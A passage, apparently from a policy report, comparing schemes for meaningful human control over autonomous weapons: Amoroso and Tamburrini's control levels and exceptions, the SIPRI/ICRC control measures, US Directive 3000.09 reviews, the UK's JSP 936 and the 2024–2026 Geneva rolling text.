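Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, kept Sharkey's levels with small changes. At their level 4, a human supervises the weapon and can override it, with no mention of a restricted time for doing so. At level 5, people set the mission's goals and then take no further part. They mainly changed how the levels are used, arguing in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a working paper for ICRAC, that no single level suits every weapon.

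If every weapon had to operate at level 1 or 2, armies would have to stop using automatic defences such as the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS. These systems shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or shells, and a person who had to choose each target would often be too slow. The people they protect would be less safe, and civilians would gain little if the systems fire only at incoming munitions.

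A loose standard fails for other weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's example is the Dutch "wider loop", under which people exercise control when they plan the attack. This can work for a target that planners already know about and can confidently locate. It helps little when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because the planners do not know what it will find. Civilians may also enter the area after activation, and the state still has a duty of care towards them but has left nobody in a position to fulfil it.

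Amoroso and Tamburrini object to requiring level 4 in every case because armies could then build ever faster offensive weapons, with supervisors who formally had a veto but could no longer follow what was happening.

### A strict default with agreed exceptions

If the level is to vary, something else has to stay constant. Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for the human from the main legal and ethical objections to autonomous weapons:

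- As a "fail-safe actor", the human helps to prevent a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm.
- As an "accountability attractor", the human meets the legal conditions for someone to bear responsibility if the attack breaks the law.
- As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a person, and not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. This includes the lives of enemy soldiers.

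A lower level of control is acceptable only if a human can still perform all three roles. The default is level 1 or 2 until states agree that a particular use of a particular weapon meets this condition. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, call this default "prudential" because it is hard to predict how autonomous weapons will behave.

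States would write the exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon does, where it does it and how. "What" covers whether the mission is offensive or defensive, whether planners already know the target, and whether the target is a person, an inhabited object or an empty one. "Where" covers how quickly the surroundings change and who else is there, including civilians, friendly forces and the enemy's autonomous machines. "How" covers abilities that make the weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning from data or acting in a swarm. The "then" part gives the level of control the law would require.

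Amoroso and Tamburrini offer guidance for writing such rules, not finished treaty language. Put into the if-then form, two of the exceptions in their 2020 article would read roughly like this:

- **Defence against objects.** If a weapon has only defensive functions and attacks only objects, then level 4 is enough, and an operator must supervise it and be able to override it. For systems that protect a vehicle by shooting down rockets, such as the Israeli Trophy, the exception does not apply where there are many civilians.
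- **Limited communications.** If a weak radio link makes levels 1 and 2 impracticable, and either people chose the target during planning or the weapon searches a fully structured setting such as the high seas, then level 3 is enough. A person must confirm before the attack that nothing has changed that would make it unlawful.

The second rule relies on the kind of approval that Sharkey rejects. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that automation bias makes level 3 unsuitable as a general policy. Under their exception, people have already made the main decision and the approver only has to look for changes. That is probably easier than judging a stranger's name on a list, but the approver still needs a current view of the target, which a link that can carry one compressed photograph may not provide.

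Unpredictable abilities count in the other direction. Amoroso and Tamburrini call loitering, learned decision-making and swarming a "compelling factor" in favour of level 1 or 2. Their working paper lists deserts among the structured settings that could justify level 3, but a Harpy searching a desert for radars loiters for up to nine hours. They do not specify which consideration prevails when the two conflict, so negotiators would have to decide.

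Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on time and space are so tight that every targeting decision can be traced to a person. In their guided-missile example, if an officer fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the officer has chosen the targets, and the attack counts as level 1. The British Brimstone missile can also search for targets within a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. It cannot loiter, so the operator must be convinced that the box contains valid targets, or the missile will be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and leave it out of their exceptions. The sensor-fused munitions that search a field for hot engines raise the same problem.

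The Royal Air Force reached a similar conclusion about Brimstone in practice. The original version worked only in autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a laser-guided version so that a person could select the target. In this one case, an armed force that already owned an autonomous weapon paid for more human control.

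### What a treaty would add

Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the default and the exceptions in a treaty, together with duties on training and design. They say operators should get understandable information about the machine's data and an explanation of why it recommends an attack. In 2019 they judged that most systems based on deep neural networks could not provide this and were therefore incompatible with meaningful human control. They made some allowance for defences that must react in a split second, where a display might use colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

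States would also tell each other which weapons they wanted to operate below the default, and which exception they relied on. Amoroso and Tamburrini also borrow a proposal that states keep records of each engagement and hand them to a treaty organisation if there is enough evidence to suspect a violation. This would partly fix the main weakness of a political declaration, which is that each government judges its own conduct.

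Such a treaty would also reverse the effect of a veto. A single objection in Geneva can now prevent a new limit, but it would keep the limit in place if the strict default were already law and exceptions needed consensus. Armed powers would see this before they signed, and would probably insist that the original text include the exceptions they wanted.

### The SIPRI and ICRC approach

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) start from the reasons for wanting human control and work out what people would have to do to satisfy them, rather than assigning a level of control to each weapon.

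There are two legal reasons for human control. Humanitarian law requires people to make certain judgements, which sensor measurements cannot replace. Users also have a duty to limit a weapon's effects, which they can do only if they can foresee those effects.

Experts at a workshop held by SIPRI and the ICRC in Stockholm in June 2019 disagreed about how far technology could help. Some thought better machines might eventually overcome these difficulties and need less user control. Others thought the law requires people to make certain judgements, however good the machines become. Both groups accepted the same practical minimum of control over the weapon's settings, its surroundings and how people interact with it. Governments could therefore adopt such measures without first resolving the legal dispute.

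The ethical reasons are partly about results and partly about the decision itself. An unpredictable weapon may kill civilians, which is bad however the decision was made. Some people also hold that a human should consciously decide to use force and be able to explain why. An autonomous weapon separates that decision from its consequences in time, in space and in the user's understanding. Engineers might program a weapon not to fire at a white flag, but without a supervisor who could intervene, nobody could show mercy when the law permits the attack.

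A strict demand for a conscious decision about every use of force would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues suggest a possible exception for military targets with no people inside, such as missiles. They do not adopt the strict demand, but they conclude that weapons aimed at people need additional limits.

Armies have their own reasons for wanting control, since a weapon that misreads its surroundings may hit friendly forces or something the commander wanted to leave alone. Boulanin and colleagues expect weapons to remain somewhat unpredictable however sophisticated their software becomes, because the unpredictability comes partly from the surroundings.

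They also warn that supervision takes more people than one might expect. They cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

A payload is equipment that the vehicle carries. Under the formula, one vehicle with one payload needs three people. If ten Warmate munitions count as ten vehicles with one payload each, the formula gives 21 people, whereas the manufacturer claims that one operator is enough. The formula is only a rule of thumb, and too many people can get in each other's way, but the difference is large enough to make the manufacturer's claim worth testing.

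### Who, what, when and how

Boulanin and colleagues divide the practical problem into four questions. Their answer to "who" must exercise control is everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack, not just the operator at the screen. Their answer to "what" these people must control is the use of the weapon in a specific attack, including its consequences. An army with a strict chain of command over its launchers still lacks this control if nobody knows what the munitions will hit.

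In Boulanin and colleagues' scheme, human control starts with the first study for a new weapon and ends with a review after the attack, but they give most weight to the moment of use. If a legal review concludes that someone must be able to stop the weapon, engineers have to build a way to stop it, and the army has to train the operator. But even a careful designer cannot know in advance what will be beside a tank at the time of an attack.

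"How" is where the control measures come in. They fall into three groups:

- **Limits on the weapon's parameters.** These cover the types of target, how narrow the target profile is, the area and duration of operation, and the number and type of munitions. A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its limits. Planners can also enter a no-strike list of places such as hospitals.
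- **Limits on the environment.** Commanders can use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- **Human-machine interaction during use.** Operators watch the weapon and its surroundings, and can veto an attack, abort the mission or switch the weapon off. This requires training, a working link and a display that people can understand.

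The Geneva drafts of 2024 to 2026 contain similar measures. The groups overlap a little, because a time limit is a setting on the weapon but also restricts how much its surroundings can change. The right combination depends on the weapon, the environment and the people who operate it. The combination is meant to give users reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and enough influence over the attack that it follows their own judgement.

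### Trading one limit for another

When one type of control is weak, a commander can rely more on the others. Suppose a weapon searches a stretch of sea for warships, but its software sometimes mistakes a ferry for one. Patrol aircraft have confirmed that no civilian ships are in the search area or within 40 kilometres of it, and the ferries in the region sail slower than 40 kilometres an hour. If the weapon switches itself off after an hour, no ferry can reach the area while the weapon is active.

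With a limit of six hours, the patrols would have to clear the sea for 240 kilometres around. If they could not, someone would have to watch for approaching ships and be able to stop the weapon in time. A short time limit can therefore replace a large patrol, and a reliable supervisor can partly replace the time limit or the patrol. The figures are invented, but a staff officer could do the same calculation with real speeds and distances.

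Boulanin and colleagues describe several trade-offs of this kind. A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area and a fail-safe. If the enemy may jam the link, the commander should tighten the limits on targets rather than count on an operator's veto. When many missiles approach a ship together, the crew cannot assess each one, so control depends more on clearing the surrounding area and on the gun's settings. Supervision can also vary within one mission. A munition may need less attention on the way to its target area than once it is there, armed and searching.

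### Where the trade stops

The need for human supervision is clearest for weapons that attack people, because a soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound at any moment, and neither a time limit nor a fence around the area can detect this. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that such weapons are likely to need human supervision in all circumstances, or even direct remote control, in which case they would no longer be autonomous. They accept that supervision might be unnecessary only for weapons that attack objects, and only in narrow circumstances where the other limits reliably protect people.

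Limits on the environment can also fail. Armies have fenced minefields and put up warning signs for decades, but these measures did not protect civilians well enough, and states prohibited anti-personnel mines in 1997. Keeping civilians out is even harder in a populated area, where people have homes to return to. A target profile that fits both army trucks and civilian ones is acceptable only if someone can reliably keep civilian trucks out of the area.

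Other measures cannot replace the duty to judge. A commander who has cleared an area must still decide whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm is proportionate. Human involvement in design or early planning does not replace this decision. Boulanin and colleagues think that most foreseeable situations will require all three groups of measures, in different proportions.

Sometimes no combination of controls is acceptable. In a town the commander cannot exclude civilians, and if jamming also prevents supervision, the only control left is the weapon's settings. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that settings alone will be enough in most combat situations. Unless the target is something like an incoming missile, the commander should choose another weapon or wait.

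*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, an article in the journal *Laws*, arranges similar considerations into five linked "facets": awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Awareness means understanding the weapon and the situation on the ground. It informs both weaponeering, roughly the matching of a weapon to a target, and control of the context in which people use the weapon. Awareness and context control together make the weapon's effects predictable, and the facets jointly support accountability. The order is useful for finding mistakes. For example, if a commander does not know that a sensor misidentifies ferries as warships, every later decision about the search area will start from a false assumption.

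### What a commander would do differently

The table below applies the schemes to three uses of weapons and targeting software. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the answer only for the ship's gun, so the other entries are inferences from the general rules.

| Use | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Boulanin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun fires automatically at missiles in mid-ocean | Not allowed | Allowed as an agreed exception, with a supervisor who can override it | Allowed if the area is clear, the settings are tight and someone supervises |
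| Harpy without a radio link searches a desert for radars | Not allowed | Not allowed, unless tight limits mean that a person has in effect chosen the target | Possibly allowed, with a narrow profile, a short search and nobody else at risk |
| Officer selects houses in a town from a list made by software | Allowed if the officer properly deliberates | Allowed under the default | Allowed if the officer properly deliberates and can still respond to changes |

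The schemes differ most over the Harpy. A commander following Amoroso and Tamburrini would look up the level of control that the agreed rules require for the weapon and find that it needs a link. Without one, the commander could not launch it, even if the desert were empty. A commander following Boulanin and colleagues would ask who could enter the area, how long the search would last and what else emits a similar signal. If the answers were good enough, the launch might go ahead, although the presence of a crew at the radar would still raise an ethical concern.

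Levels give commanders less help with details that can matter a great deal, such as how long a weapon searches. At level 3, an operator approves the target whether the search lasts ten minutes or nine hours. A commander who works through the control measures has to set the duration deliberately. But the measures also give commanders more room to be optimistic, and one who badly wants to destroy the radar may persuade himself that the desert is empty. An army could reduce both risks by fixing a minimum level for each weapon and requiring commanders to set the other limits for each attack.

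### Could soldiers use the schemes?

One objection is that ordinary soldiers could not apply either scheme in combat. Boulanin and colleagues list thirteen characteristics to consider (six of the weapon, four of the environment and three of the users) but provide no formula for weighing them. A captain with twenty minutes to prepare an attack has no time to debate whether low observability outweighs a simple sensor.

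If-then rules are quicker to use, but someone still has to decide whether a rule applies to a given case. A gun that protects a ship is defensive, but it is less obvious whether the same gun is "exclusively defensive" when the ship is leading an assault on a harbour. The high seas count as a structured setting, but a busy strait may not.

The objection is weaker if soldiers do not have to apply the whole scheme themselves. Lawyers, engineers and senior staff could work through the characteristics beforehand, as they would for Devitt's advance control directive, and give the captain a short card listing the resulting limits. The captain would then check whether the situation is still within those limits. Boulanin and colleagues recommend user trials before an army buys a weapon, and these could test whether people can make that check under pressure. But the captain must be free to refuse an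 attack that is within the limits but still looks wrong, because that judgement legally rests with the people who carry out the attack.

Another objection is that levels invite box-ticking. An army could record that an officer approved each target and report that it operates at level 3, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on each. Boulanin and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that if approval is only a rubber stamp, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Control measures can also be reduced to box-ticking. The Patriot units in Iraq could have recorded that they had a human supervisor and were able to abort on the days they shot down friendly aircraft.

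The evidence for both schemes is also thin. Amoroso and Tamburrini support theirs with legal and ethical arguments and examples of existing weapons. Participants in the Stockholm workshop discussed fictional but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the presence of civilians, the target profile and the weapon's abilities, and found that no single combination of measures suited every case. The exercise was useful, but it could not show whether officers in the field would choose sensible limits or notice when those limits had stopped working.

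A harder test would give the same mission to several military staffs working independently. If one staff allowed a search of twenty minutes and another allowed six hours, the scheme would be too vague to serve as guidance, even if each could defend its answer. The United Nations scenarios of 2026 could supply the missions. The organisers could change the situation during the exercise, for example by sending a fishing boat into the area, and record who noticed and whether they stopped the weapon in time.

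## National procedures in the United States and the United Kingdom

The defence ministries of the United States and the United Kingdom both combine a general statement of what people must contribute with procedures. In the United States, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The British ministry has a common set of rules for all its uses of AI, and a senior officer in each of its major organisations oversees compliance.

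### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, contains the main American rules. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The United States removed a shorter form of this phrase from its international declaration in 2023.

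In a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States explained why it does not set a fixed level of human judgment. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, between war at sea and war on land, and even between functions of one weapon, since a computer performs some functions better than a person. For example, software steers a homing missile better than a human could, but that is no reason to let software choose the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for Congress, explains that human judgment requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

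The 2018 argument against a single level of human judgment for every weapon is a good one, but it does not show a designer how to work out the level for a particular weapon. The directive does not define "appropriate" either. It does set requirements and, for some weapons, lists the people who must agree that the designers have met them.

### Testing and interfaces

The requirements on testing and interfaces cover both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Engineers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. After the first operational tests, the department collects data on the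 system and tests later changes to check that they have not weakened its safety features.

Operators must be able to understand the interface easily. It should show which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, and give feedback on the system's status. In the second Patriot loss in 2003, a display that met this rule might have warned the tactical director that bringing the launchers to ready in automatic mode would start an engagement.

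The armed services must also certify that operators have had the training to exercise appropriate judgement. The directive leaves the length and content of that training to the services.

The directive excludes several kinds of technology, including mines, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. A database that recommends houses as targets would probably belong in the last group, even though an officer may kill people on its advice. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, software like Lavender could face some of the same tests as a missile.

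The US directive does not ban any type of weapon. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limit on developing autonomous weapons. Most of the extra pages clarify the procedure.

### Which weapons senior officials review

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless its intended use fits one of four exemptions:

- The weapon is only semi-autonomous, with no mode in which the department intends it to work autonomously.
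- An operator supervises it, and it attacks objects to defend a base with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that leave little time or come in great numbers.
- An operator supervises it, and it attacks objects to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.
- It applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, to objects.

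The second exemption resembles the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for defensive weapons, for similar reasons. But a Patriot battery defending an air base against missiles would also fit this exemption, because the exemption depends on what the department intends the weapon to hit. In 2003, Patriot crews who intended to hit missiles killed three friendly aircrew. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also withhold part of their exception where many civilians are present, but the directive contains no such condition.

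The third exemption does not require the attack to be urgent. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could be exempt even if its operator had several minutes to assess each approaching drone.

An exemption removes only the senior review. The service must still test the weapon, obtain a legal review, train the operators and meet the requirement for appropriate judgement. Supervision must allow an operator to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Read strictly, this is demanding, since two seconds to veto an attack may be too little time to prevent such damage. The department's purchasing rules should also require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding.

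Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends partly on how people use it, so inspecting the hardware is not always enough to classify it. A missile that finds its target only after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will encounter only the chosen target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already work fully autonomously, but the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy.

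### One drone's path through the review

Suppose the US Army wants a drone to find and destroy mobile missile launchers. The drone can search for two hours, using image-recognition software to look for one model of launcher. Normally an operator watches the video and selects each target. If the enemy jams the link, the drone continues to search and attacks any launcher of that model.

The drone is semi-autonomous when the link is working. Without the link, the operator has chosen only a model of vehicle, which does not count as a selected target under the directive, although a particular column of launchers would. The Army intends to use both modes, so the drone counts as autonomous. No exemption applies because the drone searches for targets instead of defending a base or vehicle, so the Army has to submit it for review.

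The first review comes before formal development, which normally starts when engineers have finished a preliminary design and shown that the technology is mature. Early research does not need this review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, conduct the first review. For the second, before the Army fields the drone, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All three officials must approve at each stage. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners supports them.

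| Subject | What reviewers verify before formal development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the necessary capabilities | Demonstrations have shown that the interface, training and tactics allow appropriate judgement |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
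| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

In the first review, the officials also consider limits on the time and area of an attack. If the drone cannot finish an attack within those limits, it must get further input from an operator or stop. It cannot get that input if its link is jammed, so the Army has to build in an automatic stop. The general phrase thus leads to a requirement that engineers can implement and testers can check.

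It is less clear when the drone should stop. A civilian lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in two hours, but only about 17 in twenty minutes. A careful reviewer might therefore insist that the drone stop within twenty minutes of the link failing. But the directive requires the limits to be consistent with what commanders and operators intend, so a commander who intends a two-hour search could argue that a two-hour limit complies. The reviewers must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, but even this requirement refers to the commander's intent.

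In testing, the drone might attack fuel tankers by mistake in 6 of 200 trials. The directive does not state whether this rate of 3 per cent is too high. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the aims of the mission, and makes the research office responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A threshold may exist elsewhere in the department's rules. If the officials have no such figure, they must decide for themselves whether to send the drone back to the engineers for more work.

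After approval, the Army might update the software so that the drone also attacks radar vehicles. The drone needs a fresh review at both stages if the new targets differ substantially from those the officials approved, or if the environment does, such as a town instead of open country. The Army has to recognise that the change is substantial. It can ask the working group for advice but does not have to.

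In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The requirements for testing, legal review and appropriate human judgement would still apply, but the reviewing officials would no longer have to check that they had been met before fielding.

### What happened to the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, and a new version could change any of the rules above.

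An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but frequent revisions also make the word "appropriate" easier to redefine. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth within a week of the memorandum. He was concerned that a hurried update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement, and he warned that the victims of a weaker policy could include American troops hit by friendly fire (Gallego, 2026).

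Congress could define the phrase in law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the defence bill under discussion in June 2026 did not explain what human judgement would look like in practice.

In April, US officials approved a revised manual on how American forces pick targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg journalists read the manual, and NDTV carries their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, and envisages later systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department always keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both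 descriptions can be accurate, because the passage in the manual is about the future. The official's assurance would no longer be accurate if humans moved to monitoring actions that AI initiates.

In late September Hegseth also told officials to speed up approval of weapons against drones. Under his memorandum, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a commander's request has to sign an explanation. Many such weapons defend bases, so an autonomous one with a human supervisor could well be exempt from senior review. The legal review would then be one of the few remaining chances for someone outside the project to object. Ten days may be very little time to review new software that selects its own targets, though it may be plenty for a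 minor variant of a familiar gun.

### The British rules

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's policy statement on military AI, accepts AI in weapons but rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates.

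The second option matters most for weapons that operate without a radio link. A commander who sets a small search area and a short time limit for a munition counts as involved under the policy, even if nobody can recall the munition. "Involvement" is also a weaker word than "judgment", which requires a person at least to consider whether to attack. An officer who only turns a key is still involved in a launch. The word "context" helps a little, because officials can see from it what the level of involvement should depend on. The United States gave that explanation separately, in its working paper.

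The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) implements the ministry's AI policy. It is a joint service publication (JSP), a document that sets rules for the whole ministry. It requires developers and users to follow national and international law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. It covers ethics governance and the whole life of a system, as well as quality, safety, security and assurance (the evidence that a system deserves the trust people place in it).

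Britain's JSP 936 applies to systems that use AI, while the American directive applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. A British munition with a simple radar seeker and no AI could therefore fall outside JSP 936, but an American munition of the same design would need senior review if it searched for its own targets. A British database that recommended people as targets would come under JSP 936 if it used AI, but the American directive might not cover a similar database because it is not a weapon. The law of armed conflict also obliges Britain to review the legality of new weapons, whether or not JSP 936 applies to them.

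Responsibility for compliance lies with the Responsible AI Senior Officers. The UK Defence Journal reports that every major organisation in the ministry has appointed one. They are close enough to the projects to know the details, an advantage over a distant committee. But they also belong to the organisations they oversee, so their independence depends on whether they can delay a system that their colleagues want.

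A second part of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but the ministry has not released it to the public. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says indicates how the ministry expects people to design AI systems and provide evidence for them.

Putting the rules into practice has been slow. In May 2024, before the present version of JSP 936 appeared, the UK Ministry of Defence briefed its ethics advisers on early efforts by the Army and the agency that buys submarines. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024) records the remark that "Responsible AI is not free", because training, skills and technical assurance all need money. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and were still examining practical obstacles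 to applying them.

Units may also need to write their own instructions until their ministry issues them. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, compares the phrases that Australia's partners use and offers five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine does not yet include such procedures.

### Could an outsider detect a breach?

The American directive, including its flow chart of exemptions, and the first part of JSP 936 are public, but it is much harder to find out what officials have done under them.

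The full review under the American policy seems to have gone unused for the policy's first ten years. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, confirmed at a conference in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered it (FedScoop, *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). The prospect of a review may have discouraged the services from proposing weapons that would need one, or all the weapons they wanted may have fitted an exemption. An outsider would need the written reasons for the exemptions to tell which.

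The department has since been less forthcoming. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders would therefore be unable to tell whether a weapon had passed its review or a service had skipped the review.

Failures in the field would be no easier to see. Suppose a crew used the imagined drone's autonomous mode over a town, where the officials had not approved that mode. Video of the explosion would not show which mode the crew had used or what the officials had approved. Someone would need the flight log and the review file, and both would probably be secret.

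In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal departments for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The 10 included weapons and other tools, and some were at an early stage. The survey assessed them against six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 memo, which the department encourages projects to follow but does not treat as binding. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo. However, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

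Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and the survey did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09. The answer about monitoring is still a bad sign, because an autonomous weapon that needs senior review cannot pass the second stage without a monitoring regime. The auditors also found that the division responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. A staff that small can write guidance but will struggle to help 300 project teams apply it.

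The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a public report on the work of the Responsible AI Senior Officers. Outsiders can use it to learn that these posts exist and to hold the ministry to its promises. But the report is written from the officers' point of view, so it is weaker evidence than an audit. To judge whether a particular weapon had enough human involvement, a reader would also need the assessment of that weapon and the criteria in the unpublished toolkit.

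### A ministry as its own judge

The main criticism of both systems is that the same ministry defines "appropriate" and decides whether its own conduct was appropriate. It wants the weapon, has usually paid for much of it already, and bears the cost of any delay. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for more openness about the American reviews and clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs one. Critics have had a further argument since June 2026, because the Pentagon can now revise the standard every year.

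Defenders of the two systems can reply that only the user knows the weapon and the mission. An inspector from another country would not know which decoys confuse the drone's camera, or what the launchers might do if they survive. Much of that information has to stay secret. Without it, the inspector might forbid a safe search over an empty sea or allow a dangerous one beside a town.

This is a strong reason to let the ministry choose the level of human judgement for each weapon, but a weaker reason to let it alone check that choice. The American directive requires the Army to convince officials who will not operate the drone themselves. The Patriot cases also count against the reply, because the crew that shot down the Tornado did not know about the faulty transponder or the poorly planned return route. Investigators discovered both afterwards.

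Britain conducted that investigation, although the battery was American. Allies share a great deal of secret information, and Britain had good reason to look hard for the cause because its own aircrew had died. Civilians in enemy territory have no ally with comparable access to investigate on their behalf, so an arrangement of this kind would protect them less.

Suppliers might provide another check through contracts that forbid certain uses of their software. In January 2026 Hegseth tried to prevent this by ordering that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law and the department's own policy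 determine when a person must be involved. The clause therefore makes human control depend more on a policy that the department can rewrite, though a government can reasonably object to a company deciding how it fights.

An auditor who works for the legislature and has a security clearance is a better candidate, because this preserves both secrecy and the commander's freedom to choose. But the auditor needs something to compare the conduct with. If the file on the drone records only that the level of human judgement was appropriate, an audit can establish little more than that three officials signed it. The auditor can check the flight log for compliance if the file instead states that the drone must stop searching twenty minutes after it loses its link, and explains why.

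## The Geneva text on human judgement and control, 2024 to 2026

The drone's file will include a twenty-minute limit only if someone is required to write it down. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva worked on a text that would ask every state to set such limits on lethal autonomous weapons. Its drafts went well beyond the 2019 guiding principles, but the Group removed some of the detail in its final week.

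The parties to the convention had asked the Group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so diplomats had to draft its contents without knowing whether it would be a treaty or a declaration. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the proposals in a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. The Group had 30 days of formal meetings in three years. No part of the text counted as agreed until all of it was, so a government could still object to a sentence it had accepted earlier.

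### Which weapons the text covers

The *Rolling text* (2025), which the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems reached on 18 December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this description if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if someone uses it in a way that kills nobody. Software like Lavender would fall outside it.

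The Group was still working on this description on its last day. On 4 September 2026 the chair put on record how he understood the final version, paragraph 25 of the report. He said that the test is what a system is capable of doing, according to the United Nations transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software and is not an official record. The Group had considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it.

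This differs from the American directive, whose exemptions depend partly on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. A Harpy with a datalink can still attack on its own, so under the chair's reading it counts even if its owner promises that an operator will always choose the target.

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears to define an exclusion. If an attack's planners have picked out a particular formation, such as the tanks now crossing a certain bridge, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they have only set the weapon to search for tanks, the weapon selects the targets and the text applies. The American directive makes much the same distinction.

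### What the December draft asked of a commander

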